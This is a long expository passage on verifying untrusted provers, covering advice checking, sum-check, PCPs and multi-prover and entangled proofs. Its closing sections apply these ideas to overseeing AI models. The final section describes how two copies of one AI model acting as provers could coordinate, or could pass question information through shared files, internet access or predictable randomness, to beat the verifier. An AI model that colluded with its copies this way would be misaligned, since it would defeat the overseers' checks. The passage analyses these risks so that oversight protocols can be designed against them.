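For b = 10,000, ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, this gives 694,529 tests. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, a general bound that Aaronson credits to a 1989 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues.

The calculation covers all circuits at once, so the prover may see the tests before it builds the circuit. It can't simply store the answers, because 10,000 bits are too few to hold 695,000 unrelated answers. The verifier can also reuse the same list for every prover. If the prover has to fix its circuit before anyone draws the tests, the term b ln 2 disappears and 1,382 tests are enough. Nearly all of the 695,000 tests are therefore needed only to make the list public and reusable. For large programs, such a list becomes too long to be practical. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights would need about 1.1 trillion tests by this bound,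 but still only 1,382 if the tests are drawn after the network is fixed.

The guarantee allows up to 1% of the answers to be wrong, and the prover chooses which ones. Suppose the questions are 40 bits long, so there are about 10^12 of them. A prover can take a correct circuit and reverse its answers to 100 questions. Storing those questions takes about 4,000 bits. If the prover hasn't seen the tests, the chance that they include any of the 100 is about 1 in 16,000. If it has seen them, it can choose questions that aren't tested. In a bank's fraud filter, the 100 questions could be the payments that most need to be stopped. ONP and YP exclude this kind of manipulation because ONP allows no wrong yes-answers and YP allows no wrong answers at all.

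The bound also assumes that the verifier's later questions come from the same source as the tests. If someone else chooses those questions, the share of wrong answers can be far above 1%.

### From most questions to all of them

A verifier cannot always remove the last errors by choosing its tests more cleverly. *A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice* (Aaronson and Drucker, 2010) gives a counterexample. Suppose the right answer to every question is no, and the prover's possible circuits include, for each question, one that answers yes to that question alone. The verifier would have to test every question to rule out all of these circuits.

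The verifier can get around the problem by asking for circuits whose errors are known. It names three questions and requests three circuits, each of which must answer yes to a different one. Only one possible circuit passes each test, so the verifier knows which circuits it has received. No two of the three are wrong on the same question, so their majority vote is always right.

Aaronson and Drucker's majority-certificates lemma extends this trick to any limited set of candidates. A certificate here is a list of questions with prescribed answers that only one candidate matches, and some of the prescribed answers may be wrong. The lemma states that a small number of certificates always exists whose candidates, by majority vote, answer every question correctly. For circuits of 10,000 bits and questions of 40 bits, the argument goes as follows:

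1. Fix any probability distribution over the questions. By the same counting as before, there are 65,789 questions such that every candidate with the right answers to all of them is right at least 90% of the time under that distribution.
2. Extend this list one question at a time, choosing each prescribed answer so that at least half of the remaining candidates drop out. After at most 10,000 steps only one candidate is left.
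3. Such a certificate exists for every distribution. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there is therefore a way of drawing certificates at random that gives the right answer to every single question with probability at least 90%.
4. Draw 55 certificates in this way. The majority of their candidates is wrong on a given question with probability below 2^-40. Since there are 2^40 questions, some choice of 55 is wrong on none.

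The certificates contain at most about 4.2 million questions in total. They let the verifier answer all 10^12 questions correctly, whereas 695,000 random tests ensure only that 99% of the answers are right. But the argument proves that the certificates exist and gives no efficient way to find them. They are also pointless for ordinary circuits, because a trusted source could send the correct circuit itself in 10,000 bits.

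### Trusted bits for untrusted qubits

The lemma matters for quantum advice, where no such shortcut is known. BQP is the class of problems a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small error probability, and BQP/qpoly adds a trusted quantum state as advice. Describing an n-qubit state exactly takes exponentially many numbers in general. No one knows whether polynomially many ordinary bits of trusted advice could always replace the state.

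In 2007 Aaronson proved that trusted classical advice can verify untrusted quantum advice for most questions. The number of test questions grows only linearly with the number of qubits. He conjectured that the restriction to most questions was unavoidable. He and Drucker later refuted this conjecture with the theorem

BQP/qpoly = YQP*/poly.

In YQP*/poly, YQP is the quantum version of YP, the asterisk means the verifier tests the advice without looking at the question, and "/poly" adds trusted classical advice. An untrusted quantum state and a trusted string of ordinary bits can together do whatever a trusted quantum state can do, for every question.

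Testing a quantum state is harder than testing a circuit, because a measurement changes the state. A prover might send a state that passes the tests and is useless afterwards. Aaronson and Drucker's verifier therefore asks for many copies in separate batches. It tests a random number of batches and uses the next one, so the prover cannot know which batch the verifier will use. If many batches were bad, the verifier would probably have found one during the tests.

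Aaronson and Drucker also had to correct the definition of YQP. The earlier version in effect gave the verifier two identical copies of the state, one to test and one to use. Suppose the prover sends an equal mixture of a good state and a useless one. The first copy passes the test about half the time, but the second is useless half the time regardless of the result. Under the corrected definition, the verifier uses what remains of the state it tested, and passing the test filters out most of the useless part. If the advice is a classical string, such as a program, the verifier can test it and use the same copy, but must make sure that nobody swaps it between the test and its use.

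The theorem also limits what trusted quantum advice can do. PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether at least half of a machine's possible coin-toss outcomes lead it to accept. Yirka proved that if BQP/qpoly contained PP, then the counting hierarchy, a tower of classes built on PP, would collapse to YQP*. Aaronson had announced a similar result in 2006, but his proof required writing the advice into an oracle query, which is a string of ordinary bits and cannot hold a general quantum state. Yirka's proof avoids this step by replacing the trusted state with an untrusted one that the machine can test.

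### Generator, tester and decoder

The schemes above differ in who produces the advice, whether anyone checks it in advance and how the verifier uses it. Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, put them into a common form with three components:

- The generator receives only the length n and produces an advice string a.
- The tester receives n and a, and accepts or rejects the string before the question is known.
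- The decoder receives the question x and a, and answers the question.

For each n, the model requires two inclusions:

possible outputs of the generator ⊆ strings that the tester accepts ⊆ strings with which the decoder answers every question correctly.

The first inclusion is completeness, since the tester never rejects honest advice. The second is soundness, which holds wherever the advice came from. P/poly and YP* both allow a generator of any power. P/poly has a polynomial-time decoder and needs no tester, while YP*, the version of YP in which the verifier tests the advice without seeing the question, requires a polynomial-time tester.

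Hirsch and Volkovich's main class, OM, restricts the generator to polynomial time with a certain oracle. Its tester may be more powerful than a polynomial-time machine, but for each n, a single string must refute all the advice the tester rejects. They prove that if P/poly contained NP, OM would contain the entire polynomial hierarchy. Most researchers reject that assumption, but the result is useful in proofs by contradiction, where a smaller class is easier to rule out.

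The collapse also holds for OUM, the version of OM in which the tester accepts exactly one string for each n. A correct circuit is not unique, because rearranging its gates can give a different circuit with the same answers. Hirsch and Volkovich get uniqueness from a strict ranking of all candidate strings of a given length, in which a polynomial-time rule compares any two. The advice is the lowest-ranked string, and the tester accepts a candidate only if no other string ranks below it. The lowest-ranked string is therefore enough to refute every other candidate. Acceptance is harder to justify, because the tester has to rule out that any of exponentially many other strings ranks lower.

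When a tester accepts only one string, a prover must deliver that string or fail, so it cannot choose among several correct strings to suit its own ends. Hirsch and Volkovich leave open whether OUM equals OM, that is, whether every problem with certified advice of this kind also has unique certified advice.

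## Interactive proofs with a single prover

A prover has to support a claim about 2^n questions to certify a circuit in advance, or about 2^n assignments to show that a formula with n variables is unsatisfiable. No known kind of witness is short for all such claims, but a conversation with the prover can replace the witness if the verifier tosses coins. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar model in the same year.

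### Why the verifier needs coins

If the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can predict every question, so it can work out the whole conversation alone and send the transcript as a single message. The transcript is a witness, like the record of a helper's replies to a robust machine. The verifier can check it by running its own program on the recorded replies, so the problem is in NP.

Coin tosses change this because the prover can no longer predict the questions. Suppose the prover claims that two networks differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they don't, the shuffled network contains no information about the verifier's choice, and the prover is right only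 half the time. Over twenty rounds, its chance of answering every question correctly falls to about one in a million. A transcript written in advance would prove nothing, because anyone who makes up the coin tosses can also write down the right answers.

In this example the verifier has to keep its coin tosses secret, but Arvind and colleagues cite a result of Goldwasser and Sipser that any interactive proof can be converted into one with public coins and only a constant number of extra rounds. The number of rounds matters more. Babai showed that any fixed number of rounds can be reduced to two, and that two-round proofs stay within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. As far as anyone knows, proving more than this requires the number of rounds to grow with the length of the question.

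### The sum-check protocol

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a protocol for proving how many satisfying assignments a formula has. If the number is zero, the formula is unsatisfiable, so every problem in coNP has an interactive proof.

It begins with arithmetization, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial. NOT x becomes 1 − x, x AND y becomes xy, and x OR y becomes x + y − xy. The formula (x1 OR x2) AND x3 becomes

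g = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)·x3.

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, g equals 1 on every satisfying assignment and 0 on the others. The sum of g over all eight assignments is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, which is 3.

The protocol does its arithmetic modulo 101, so that every result is one of the numbers from 0 to 100. Because 101 is prime, a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. The verifier can also evaluate g at numbers such as 5 or 10, where it has no logical meaning. An honest conversation could go like this:

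1. The prover claims that the sum is 3. It leaves the first variable open as X, adds up g over the other two, and sends the result, X + 1. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum: 1 + 2 = 3. It draws a random number, say 5, and computes 5 + 1 = 6.
2. The claim is now that g(5, x2, x3) sums to 6 over x2 and x3. The prover leaves x2 open and sends 5 − 4X. The verifier checks that 5 + 1 = 6, draws 10, and gets −35, which is 66 modulo 101.
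3. The claim is now that g(5, 10, x3) sums to 66 over x3. The prover sends 66X. The verifier checks that 0 + 66 = 66, draws 3, and gets 198, which is 97.
4. The verifier computes g(5, 10, 3) itself. The result is (5 + 10 − 50)·3 = −105, which is also 97, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that there are 4 satisfying assignments. It cannot send X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to only 3. It has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 1, for instance 2X + 1. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than one point, because their difference has at most one root. Here the difference is X, so they agree only at 0. If the verifier draws 5, the prover has to defend the value 11 when the true value is 6, and the problem repeats in the next round. With the same random numbers as before, the conversation could continue as follows:

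| Round | True polynomial | Polynomial sent | Random number | True value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + 1 | 2X + 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 − 4X | X + 5 | 10 | 66 | 15 |
| 3 | 66X | 15X | 3 | 97 | 45 |

All three of the verifier's sums are correct, but its final computation gives g(5, 10, 3) = 97 rather than 45, so it rejects.

The prover avoids detection if the verifier draws the point where the two polynomials agree. If the first random number had been 0, both polynomials would have equaled 1, the remaining claim would have been true, and the prover could have got the false count accepted by answering honestly from then on. The prover has some choice over where this point lies, but it must send its polynomial before the verifier draws. The chance of drawing such a point is at most 1/101 in each of the three rounds, so the soundness error is at most 3/101, or about 3%.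 The best cheating strategy succeeds with probability 1 − (100/101)³, or about 2.94%.

The verifier must also check the degree of each polynomial. Without this check, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals X + 1 everywhere except at 0, where its value is 2. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and the verifier would notice the lie only if it drew 0. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof that an honest prover always succeeds and that the soundness error is at most the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field. The total degree of g is 3, so this bound is 9/101. Counting the degree in each variable separately gives the tighter bound of 3/101. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) also proves this textbook variant.

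A larger field makes the error negligible. The error in the example is at most 3/(2^61 − 1), or about 1.3 × 10^-18, when the arithmetic is done modulo the prime 2^61 − 1.

The bound remains small for formulas too large to check by hand. In a formula with 60 variables and 250 clauses, each an OR of three terms, every clause adds at most 1 to the degree of each of its three variables, so the degrees add up to at most 750. The error is at most 750/(2^61 − 1), roughly one in three quadrillion. The prover sends 60 polynomials with at most 810 coefficients in total, and the verifier evaluates the 250 clauses at a single point. There are at most 2^60 satisfying assignments, fewer than the modulus, so a sum of zero means that there are none. With more variables, the verifier needs a larger prime.

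### From counting to PSPACE

The first player can force a win in a board game if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the first player wins. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 how to interactively prove statements with alternating quantifiers like these.

Quantifiers can also be written as arithmetic. If p is a polynomial that is 0 or 1 whenever its inputs are 0 or 1, "for all x" becomes p(0)·p(1), and "there is an x" becomes 1 − (1 − p(0))(1 − p(1)). An example is the statement that for every x there is a y different from x. The polynomial for "x differs from y" is (x + y − xy)(1 − xy), which equals x when y = 0 and 1 − x when y = 1. Applying "there is a y" gives 1 − (1 − x)x = 1 − x + x². This is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the product for "for every x" is 1 and the statement is true.

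Each quantifier multiplies two polynomials and can double the degree in the remaining variables. After 60 quantifiers the degree could be around 2^60, and the verifier could not even read the prover's messages. The remedy is degree reduction, for which Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, give a compact formula: replace p(x) by

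(1 − x)·p(0) + x·p(1).

The new polynomial has the same values at x = 0 and x = 1 but degree at most 1 in x. In the example, 1 − x + x² becomes 1.

The prover must justify each reduction in an extra round. Suppose it claims that the reduced polynomial equals v at a random point r. It sends the original polynomial s(X), and the verifier checks that (1 − r)·s(0) + r·s(1) = v. The verifier then draws a new random point r′ and continues with the claim that the original polynomial equals s(r′) at r′. Reducing every remaining variable after every quantifier takes on the order of n² rounds, each with a polynomial of low degree.

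Every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a quantified formula, so PSPACE lies inside IP. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations in turn and compute how often the best possible prover would succeed. Hence IP = PSPACE. A prover more powerful than PSPACE doesn't let the verifier decide any more problems, just as an oracle beyond NP does not help a robust machine. The prover strictly increases what the verifier can decide only if PSPACE is larger than BPP, which nobody has proved. The verifier needs the formula written out to evaluate it at points such as 5 and 10, and Fortnow and Gasarch note that the proof does not relativize.

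### The work of an honest prover

To compute its first message for the formula with 60 variables, the prover has to add up g over about 10^18 assignments. The verifier avoids this exhaustive search, but the prover has to do it even when there is an easier way to see that the formula is unsatisfiable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, put the prover's time in the original theorem at 2^(c · S log S) or more, for some constant c > 0, when the computation uses S bits of memory. A computation that stops after a few steps can therefore take extremely long to prove. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) notes that an honest prover never needs more than polynomial memory but may need more than polynomial time, even for easy problems.

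If an honest prover for coNP could run in polynomial time, the verifier could run the prover itself and decide unsatisfiability alone, which would put NP inside BPP. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) use this in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* to explain why theorists let the prover take exponential time. For NP, proving a yes answer is about as hard as deciding it, because the bit-by-bit search behind Ko's theorem turns a decision procedure into a way to find proofs. The known provers for unsatisfiability need considerably more computing power than deciding it takes.

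The sum-check prover has to count satisfying assignments. Arvind and colleagues list a weaker prover that only has to decide whether a count is odd or even (the class of problems called ⊕P). The verifier adds random constraints to the formula, using a method Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986. An unsatisfiable formula still has zero satisfying assignments, an even number. A satisfiable formula with n variables is left with exactly one, an odd number, with probability at least about 1/(8n). To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, the prover therefore has to show that the count is even for many random versions of it. For 60 variables, 10,000 versions are enough to catch a satisfiable formula except with probability below one in a billion.

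Even this prover seems stronger than necessary. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time machine with coin tosses and a ⊕P oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, and unsatisfiability is only on the first level of that hierarchy. In 1994 Arvind and colleagues left open whether honest provers with the power of the polynomial hierarchy would be enough for coNP, even if the verifier could question several of them.

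The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern the permanent, a sum over all ways of matching a matrix's rows with its columns, which can count the perfect matchings of a network. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's version shows that an algebraic circuit for the n × n permanent needs size at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but is far below the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method. An honest prover that computes permanents using only addition and multiplication therefore cannot run in polynomial time. The theorem does not rule out a faster prover that works on the bits of the numbers.

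### Doubly-efficient proofs

Many people who delegate a computation already know that it is feasible and only want to avoid doing it themselves. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the example of volunteers who search ranges of numbers for Mersenne primes, where a dishonest volunteer could falsely report that a range contains none. The paper's solution first appeared in 2008. In a doubly-efficient proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is much faster, usually taking time almost linear in the length of the question. Soundness must still hold against every prover.

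The verifier could solve any such problem alone in polynomial time, with coin tosses, by playing both parts. It gains speed. Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, illustrates this with a problem similar to the search for mutual friends on Facebook, but with a group of fixed size. Suppose the prover claims that in a network of 1,000 people no five are all friends with each other. There are about 8 trillion groups of five. The sum-check protocol can prove the claim as follows:

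1. Give every person a label of 10 bits. Turn the table of friendships into a polynomial A(u, v) in the bits of two labels, with value 1 if the two are friends and 0 otherwise, and with degree at most 1 in each bit.
2. For five labels, multiply the values of A for all ten pairs. The product is 1 if all five people are friends with each other and 0 otherwise.
3. The prover claims that the sum of this product over all choices of five labels is zero, and the two parties run the sum-check protocol on its 50 variables.
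4. At the end the verifier evaluates A at ten random points. Each evaluation takes one pass through the table of about a million entries.

Each variable appears in four of the ten factors, so the soundness error modulo 2^61 − 1 is at most 200/(2^61 − 1), which is below 10^-16. The verifier performs tens of millions of operations. The prover's work grows as the fifth power of the number of people, which is polynomial because the group size is fixed.

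One of Goldreich's reasons for thinking that the verifier could not do this quickly alone is the exponential time hypothesis. An algorithm that finds groups of size t in time n^(o(t)), where the exponent grows more slowly than t, would refute the hypothesis. This reason no longer holds, because the hypothesis was refuted in October 2026.

Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol handles any computation by a circuit whose gates lie in layers, provided the wiring has a short description. The prover first sends the output. The two parties then work back towards the input:

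1. The values in each layer define a polynomial in the bits of a gate's label, just like the table of friendships.
2. A value in one layer is a sum over pairs of gates in the layer below, in which only the pair that feeds the gate counts. The sum-check protocol therefore reduces a claim about one layer to claims about two random points in the layer below.
3. The prover sends the lower layer's polynomial along the line through these two points. The verifier picks a random point on the line, so that a single claim remains.
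4. When they reach the input, the verifier evaluates its polynomial directly.

These sums run over gates that the prover has already computed, not over all possible inputs, so the prover needs only polynomial time. In a circuit with 100 layers of 2^20 gates each, or about 105 million gates, and with polynomials of degree 1 in each bit, each layer needs 40 sum-check rounds with three coefficients each, plus 21 coefficients for the line. The prover therefore sends about 14,000 numbers. With arithmetic modulo 2^61 − 1, the soundness error is roughly 10,000/(2^61 − 1), or about 4 × 10^-15.

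For a circuit of size S and depth d with an input of length n, the verifier's running time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S. This is a large saving for computations that can run mostly in parallel. If each step depends on the one before, the depth is close to the total running time and the verifier saves little.

Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a way around this obstacle in 2016 for computations that use little memory. Chen, Hong and colleagues extended it in June 2026 to every problem that a machine can solve in polynomial memory and n^(O(log n)) steps. In their protocol, the prover divides the computation into segments and sends checksums of the machine's memory at the boundaries between them. A random sample of segments would usually miss a single false one, but the checksums and further rounds make a false claim conflict with the records in many places,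 so a small sample is enough to catch it.

For a computation of T steps in memory S, their prover needs time polynomial in T, and their verifier needs time polynomial in S and 2^√(log T). When T = 2^100, 2^√(log T) is only 1,024. But for PSPACE problems whose known algorithms take 2^n steps, the verifier's bound is still more than polynomial. Goldreich shows that proofs with a polynomial-time prover and an almost linear-time verifier exist only for problems in BPP that a machine can solve in almost linear memory, since such a machine can go through all the short conversations.

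### When the prover has limits of its own

Soundness holds whatever the prover's computing power, so a weak prover can never mislead the verifier more than a strong one could. But completeness assumes that the prover can carry out its part of the protocol, so a weak prover may leave true claims unproved. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, therefore require honest provers to run in polynomial time when the protocol is used to supervise AI models, which are powerful but still bounded. They add that classical protocols need a fully specified computation, which human judgement does not provide.

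A system may also find an answer by a method that the protocol cannot use. Programs that solve satisfiability problems can often show that a formula with 250 variables is unsatisfiable by deriving a contradiction from its clauses. To convince a verifier of this, the original sum-check prover would still have to go through all 2^250 assignments, about 2 × 10^75. The program could send its derivation instead, but derivations can take up hundreds of terabytes.

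Czerner, Esparza and colleagues call a protocol competitive with an algorithm if proving takes at most a polynomial factor longer than running the algorithm. They built a competitive protocol for the Davis–Putnam procedure, a method from the 1960s that eliminates variables one at a time. The standard arithmetization does not fit the procedure's steps, so they devised another. In their experiments, compared with the conventional setting, the prover was slower by a nearly constant factor and the verifier was faster by several orders of magnitude. The result was not yet useful in practice because modern solvers are orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam.

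In November 2026 Czerner, Krauss and colleagues extended the approach to arbitrary resolution proofs, which modern solvers can produce. They needed two provers that cannot communicate. Proving time now depends on the length of the solver's derivation instead of the number of assignments, but some formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs, and the provers remain slow on those. On formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, the provers took about 150 times as long as the solver PicoSAT, while the verifier again did several orders of magnitude less work than an ordinary proof checker.

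These protocols are harder to apply to neural networks, which usually compute with rounded numbers rather than exact arithmetic modulo a prime. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) adapts the layer-by-layer protocol to approximate values and bounds the precision that the prover needs. Trained weights also have no short description from which a verifier could reconstruct the circuit. For such circuits, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier read the whole circuit once, before it knows the question, and keep a short random summary. Each summary works for only one proof, because a prover that has seen the verifier use it could exploit it in the next one.

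Limits on what a dishonest prover can compute, by contrast, can help the verifier. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. For a computation of T steps, the verifier's time grows with the memory S and the input length n, multiplied by a polynomial in a security parameter and log T, which is 100 when T = 2^100. However, soundness holds only against provers that cannot break the cryptography, so the verifier has to estimate the abilities of a party more powerful than itself.

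## Spot checks of long proofs

A verifier can't reliably check a long ordinary proof by reading only a few randomly chosen places, because a dishonest prover can reach any conclusion with a single false step. Suppose a formal proof has a million lines, one of which is false. A verifier that checks 100 random lines finds the false one with probability 1 in 10,000, and it would have to check half a million lines for an even chance.

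A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof rewritten in a format where any purported proof of a false claim fails a constant fraction of all possible checks. A verifier that runs a small random sample of these checks will therefore probably catch a false claim.

### Spreading one error over the whole proof

The basic idea comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose a proof consists of a million numbers, each below a prime larger than ten million. Some polynomial of degree below one million passes through all of them, and the prover writes down the polynomial's values at ten million points. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than a million points, so changing one number in the original proof changes more than 90% of the encoded proof.

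A code alone is not enough, because a false claim has no correct proof with which the verifier could compare the string it receives. The checks have to magnify errors too. A simple example concerns systems of quadratic equations modulo 2, where the unknowns are bits and every term is a product of two of them. Every claim in NP can be translated into the claim that such a system has a solution. A prover with a solution of n bits writes two tables. One gives the sum modulo 2 of every subset of the bits, and the other gives the sum of every set of products of two bits. The verifier then makes three kinds of check:

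1. It picks two random subsets and checks that their entries add up to the entry for the bits that lie in exactly one of them. It tests the table of products in the same way.
2. It multiplies two random entries of the first table and checks that the second table contains the result in the right place.
3. It tosses a coin for each equation, adds up the equations for which the coin shows heads, and uses the second table to check the single equation that results.

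Suppose the encoded solution violates just one of a million equations. The last check flips a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it in the sum. The sum fails exactly when it includes the violated equation, so the check detects the violation with probability 1/2.

The first check, devised by Manuel Blum and colleagues, catches tables that do not encode any string of bits. *More PCP Theorems and the Fourier Transform Technique* (Arora and Barak, 2006) proves that if a table passes with probability p, for any p above 1/2, it agrees with a properly formed table in at least a fraction p of its entries. A dishonest prover could still falsify the one entry the verifier needs for a particular sum of equations, so the verifier never reads that entry directly. It reads two entries that should add up to it, each of which, taken alone, is a random entry of the table.

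These tables are too long for practical use. With 100 unknowns, the second one has 2^10,000 entries. Polynomial codes are much shorter, but the verifier must read more for each check. Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra combined the two with a technique called proof composition. The statement that a particular check would succeed is a small claim, and the prover can add a PCP for it. Once composition has made the claims small enough, even exponentially long tables for them are short enough to use.

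### The PCP theorem

Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy completed the proof of the PCP theorem in 1992. It states that there is a whole number c such that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time verifier with these properties:

- It tosses at most d·log n coins, where n is the length of the question and d depends only on the problem, and it reads at most c bits of the proof.
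- If the claim is true, there is a proof that it always accepts.
- If the claim is false, it accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever the proof.

The number c is the same for every problem and every length. With logarithms to base 2, d·log n coins have only n^d possible outcomes, so at most c·n^d bits of the proof can ever matter, and the proof needs only polynomial length. A verifier with more time could check every outcome, so every problem with such proofs is in NP. PCPs therefore can't support more claims than written proofs of polynomial length, but they reduce how much of the proof the verifier has to read.

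The theorem can also be stated using 3-SAT. A polynomial-time translation turns every true claim into a satisfiable formula and every false claim into one where every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. The proof is an assignment, and naive sampling is enough to check it: the verifier picks a random clause and reads the three bits of the proof that the clause depends on. But Arora and Barak note that the fraction guaranteed by the original argument is less than one in a thousand. At that rate, the verifier would need more than 13,800 random clauses to reduce the soundness error to one in a million.

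### Three bits at a time

In *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results*, Håstad (2001) constructed, for every problem in NP and every ε > 0, a verifier that reads three bits of the proof, adds them modulo 2, and accepts if the sum has the required value. It accepts a correct proof of a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε and any proof of a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε. No verifier of this kind can bring the second bound below 1/2, because a string of random bits passes half the checks on average.

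Unless P equals NP, an honest proof must sometimes fail. If it always passed, the claim would be true exactly when a certain system of linear equations modulo 2 had a solution, which Gaussian elimination can decide in polynomial time.

With ε = 0.001, 20 checks bring the soundness error to 0.501^20, just under one in a million. The verifier reads at most 60 bits, however long the proof is, and an honest proof passes all 20 checks with probability at least 98%. With ε = 0.01, the verifier needs 21 checks to get the error below one in a million, and the guarantee for an honest proof falls to 81%.

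A small ε makes the proof enormous. Håstad's proofs use the long code, which represents an answer by listing the value of every possible yes-or-no function of that answer. A three-bit answer has eight possible values and so 256 such functions, while a six-bit answer has 2^64 functions. Answers must get longer as ε shrinks, but their length depends only on ε, so the proof length is still polynomial in n. Even so, nobody could store such a proof. Practical systems use much shorter proofs and read more places in them.

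### When the prover answers live

All these bounds assume that the proof is fixed before the verifier chooses its checks. Håstad points out that provers are more powerful than written proofs because their answers can depend on earlier questions.

Suppose three points are all linked to each other, and a prover falsely claims that two colours are enough to give linked points different colours. A written proof has to give each point one of the two colours, so at least one link joins two points of the same colour. A verifier that checks a random link finds the error with probability at least 1/3. But if the verifier names the link and asks a live prover for the colours of its two points, the prover can answer "red" and "blue" every time and never be caught. A live prover can beat Håstad's verifier just as easily, by choosing three bits with the required sum.

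The verifier needs a commitment, which fixes the prover's answers before the prover learns which ones the verifier will check. Storing the whole proof where the prover cannot alter it would be enough. For very long proofs, theorists have found ways to make the commitment without sending the proof.

### A second prover

Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed in 1988 that the verifier question two provers that cannot communicate with each other. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a protocol that also works for the three points. The verifier picks a random link and tosses a separate coin for each prover to decide which end of the link to send. The provers must name the same colour if they receive the same point, and different colours if they receive different points.

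Each prover sees only one point, so its answers amount to a fixed list of three colours. If the two lists are identical, at least one link has the same colour at both ends, and the verifier catches this with probability 1/6. If the lists differ at some point, then with probability 1/6 the verifier sends that point to both provers and sees two different colours. The provers therefore pass each round with probability at most 5/6, and 76 rounds reduce the soundness error to one in a million.

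The same trick can protect any PCP. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which one prover answers all the queries of a check and the other answers one of them, picked at random. This divides the probability of catching a false claim by the number of queries. For Håstad's verifier with ε = 0.001, the probability falls from about 1/2 to about 1/6, so the verifier needs 76 checks instead of 20.

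The verifier should send the 76 sets of questions one at a time. If it sends them all at once, each prover can let its answer to one question depend on the others, and Arora and Barak note that the error can then be larger than the product of the errors of the separate rounds. Ran Raz proved that the error still shrinks exponentially as the number of sets grows, though possibly more slowly.

Two provers can support claims whose proofs are too long for anyone to send. An example from NEXP is the claim that three colours suffice for a network of 2^100 points described by a short program. The honest provers work out a colouring and encode it, and the verifier asks about a few places in the encoding, each of which it can name in polynomially many bits. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that this works for all of NEXP and for nothing beyond it:

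MIP = NEXP,

where MIP stands for interactive proofs with several separated provers. Since NEXP is larger than NP, some of these claims have no short witness at all. The honest provers may need exponential time, however, and Guan and colleagues point out that the theorem does not relativize.

### Entangled provers

Separated provers can still correlate their answers without exchanging messages. Sharing random numbers does not improve their best chance of passing, since the bound of 5/6 holds for every pair of lists that the numbers could select. Measuring entangled particles can raise that chance to 7/8, because it lets two provers always agree when they receive the same point and differ three times in four when they receive different points.

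A protocol that is sound against ordinary provers may therefore fail against entangled ones. Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick showed in 2012 that NEXP protocols can withstand entanglement. As *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) explains, the provers' greater ability also lets the verifier set harder tasks. Ji and colleagues took this to its limit and proved

MIP* = RE,

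where MIP* is the version of MIP with entangled provers. RE is the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every yes-answer but may run forever when the answer is no. It includes Turing's undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops.

To prove that a program stops, honest provers have to run it to the end and share an entangled state that may have to grow with the running time. The verifier has no time to write out all the questions such a long computation requires, so the protocol makes the provers generate questions themselves by measuring their particles. Further tests detect provers that measure something else. The provers can pass with certainty if the program stops, and with probability at most 1/2 if it never does. No algorithm can compute in advance how large the entangled state has to be, so the theorem describes what is possible in principle. The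 result also depends on how physicists model entanglement. According to *MIPco=coRE* (2025), a more permissive model replaces RE with coRE, so provers can show that a program never stops rather than that it stops.

### Two copies of one AI model

If the two provers are copies of one AI model, each can predict how the other would answer any given question, because they have the same weights. The MIP theorems already allow for this kind of coordination, since the provers can agree on any joint strategy before the questions arrive. In the example of the three points, copies that predict each other's answers perfectly still fail at least one time in six, because neither is told which point the other has to colour. Current models run on ordinary hardware, so they lack the extra correlations that entanglement provides.

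Honest copies must agree on a single colouring. A network may have thousands of valid colourings, and two copies that each picked one at random would contradict each other. This can happen even with identical weights if the copies choose their words at random, so they also need the same random seed or a rule for picking one colouring.

The verifier has to block every channel that could carry information about the questions from one copy to the other. Such channels include shared files and internet access. The verifier can also create one by accident, for example by quoting one copy's answer to the other or choosing questions with random numbers the copies can predict.

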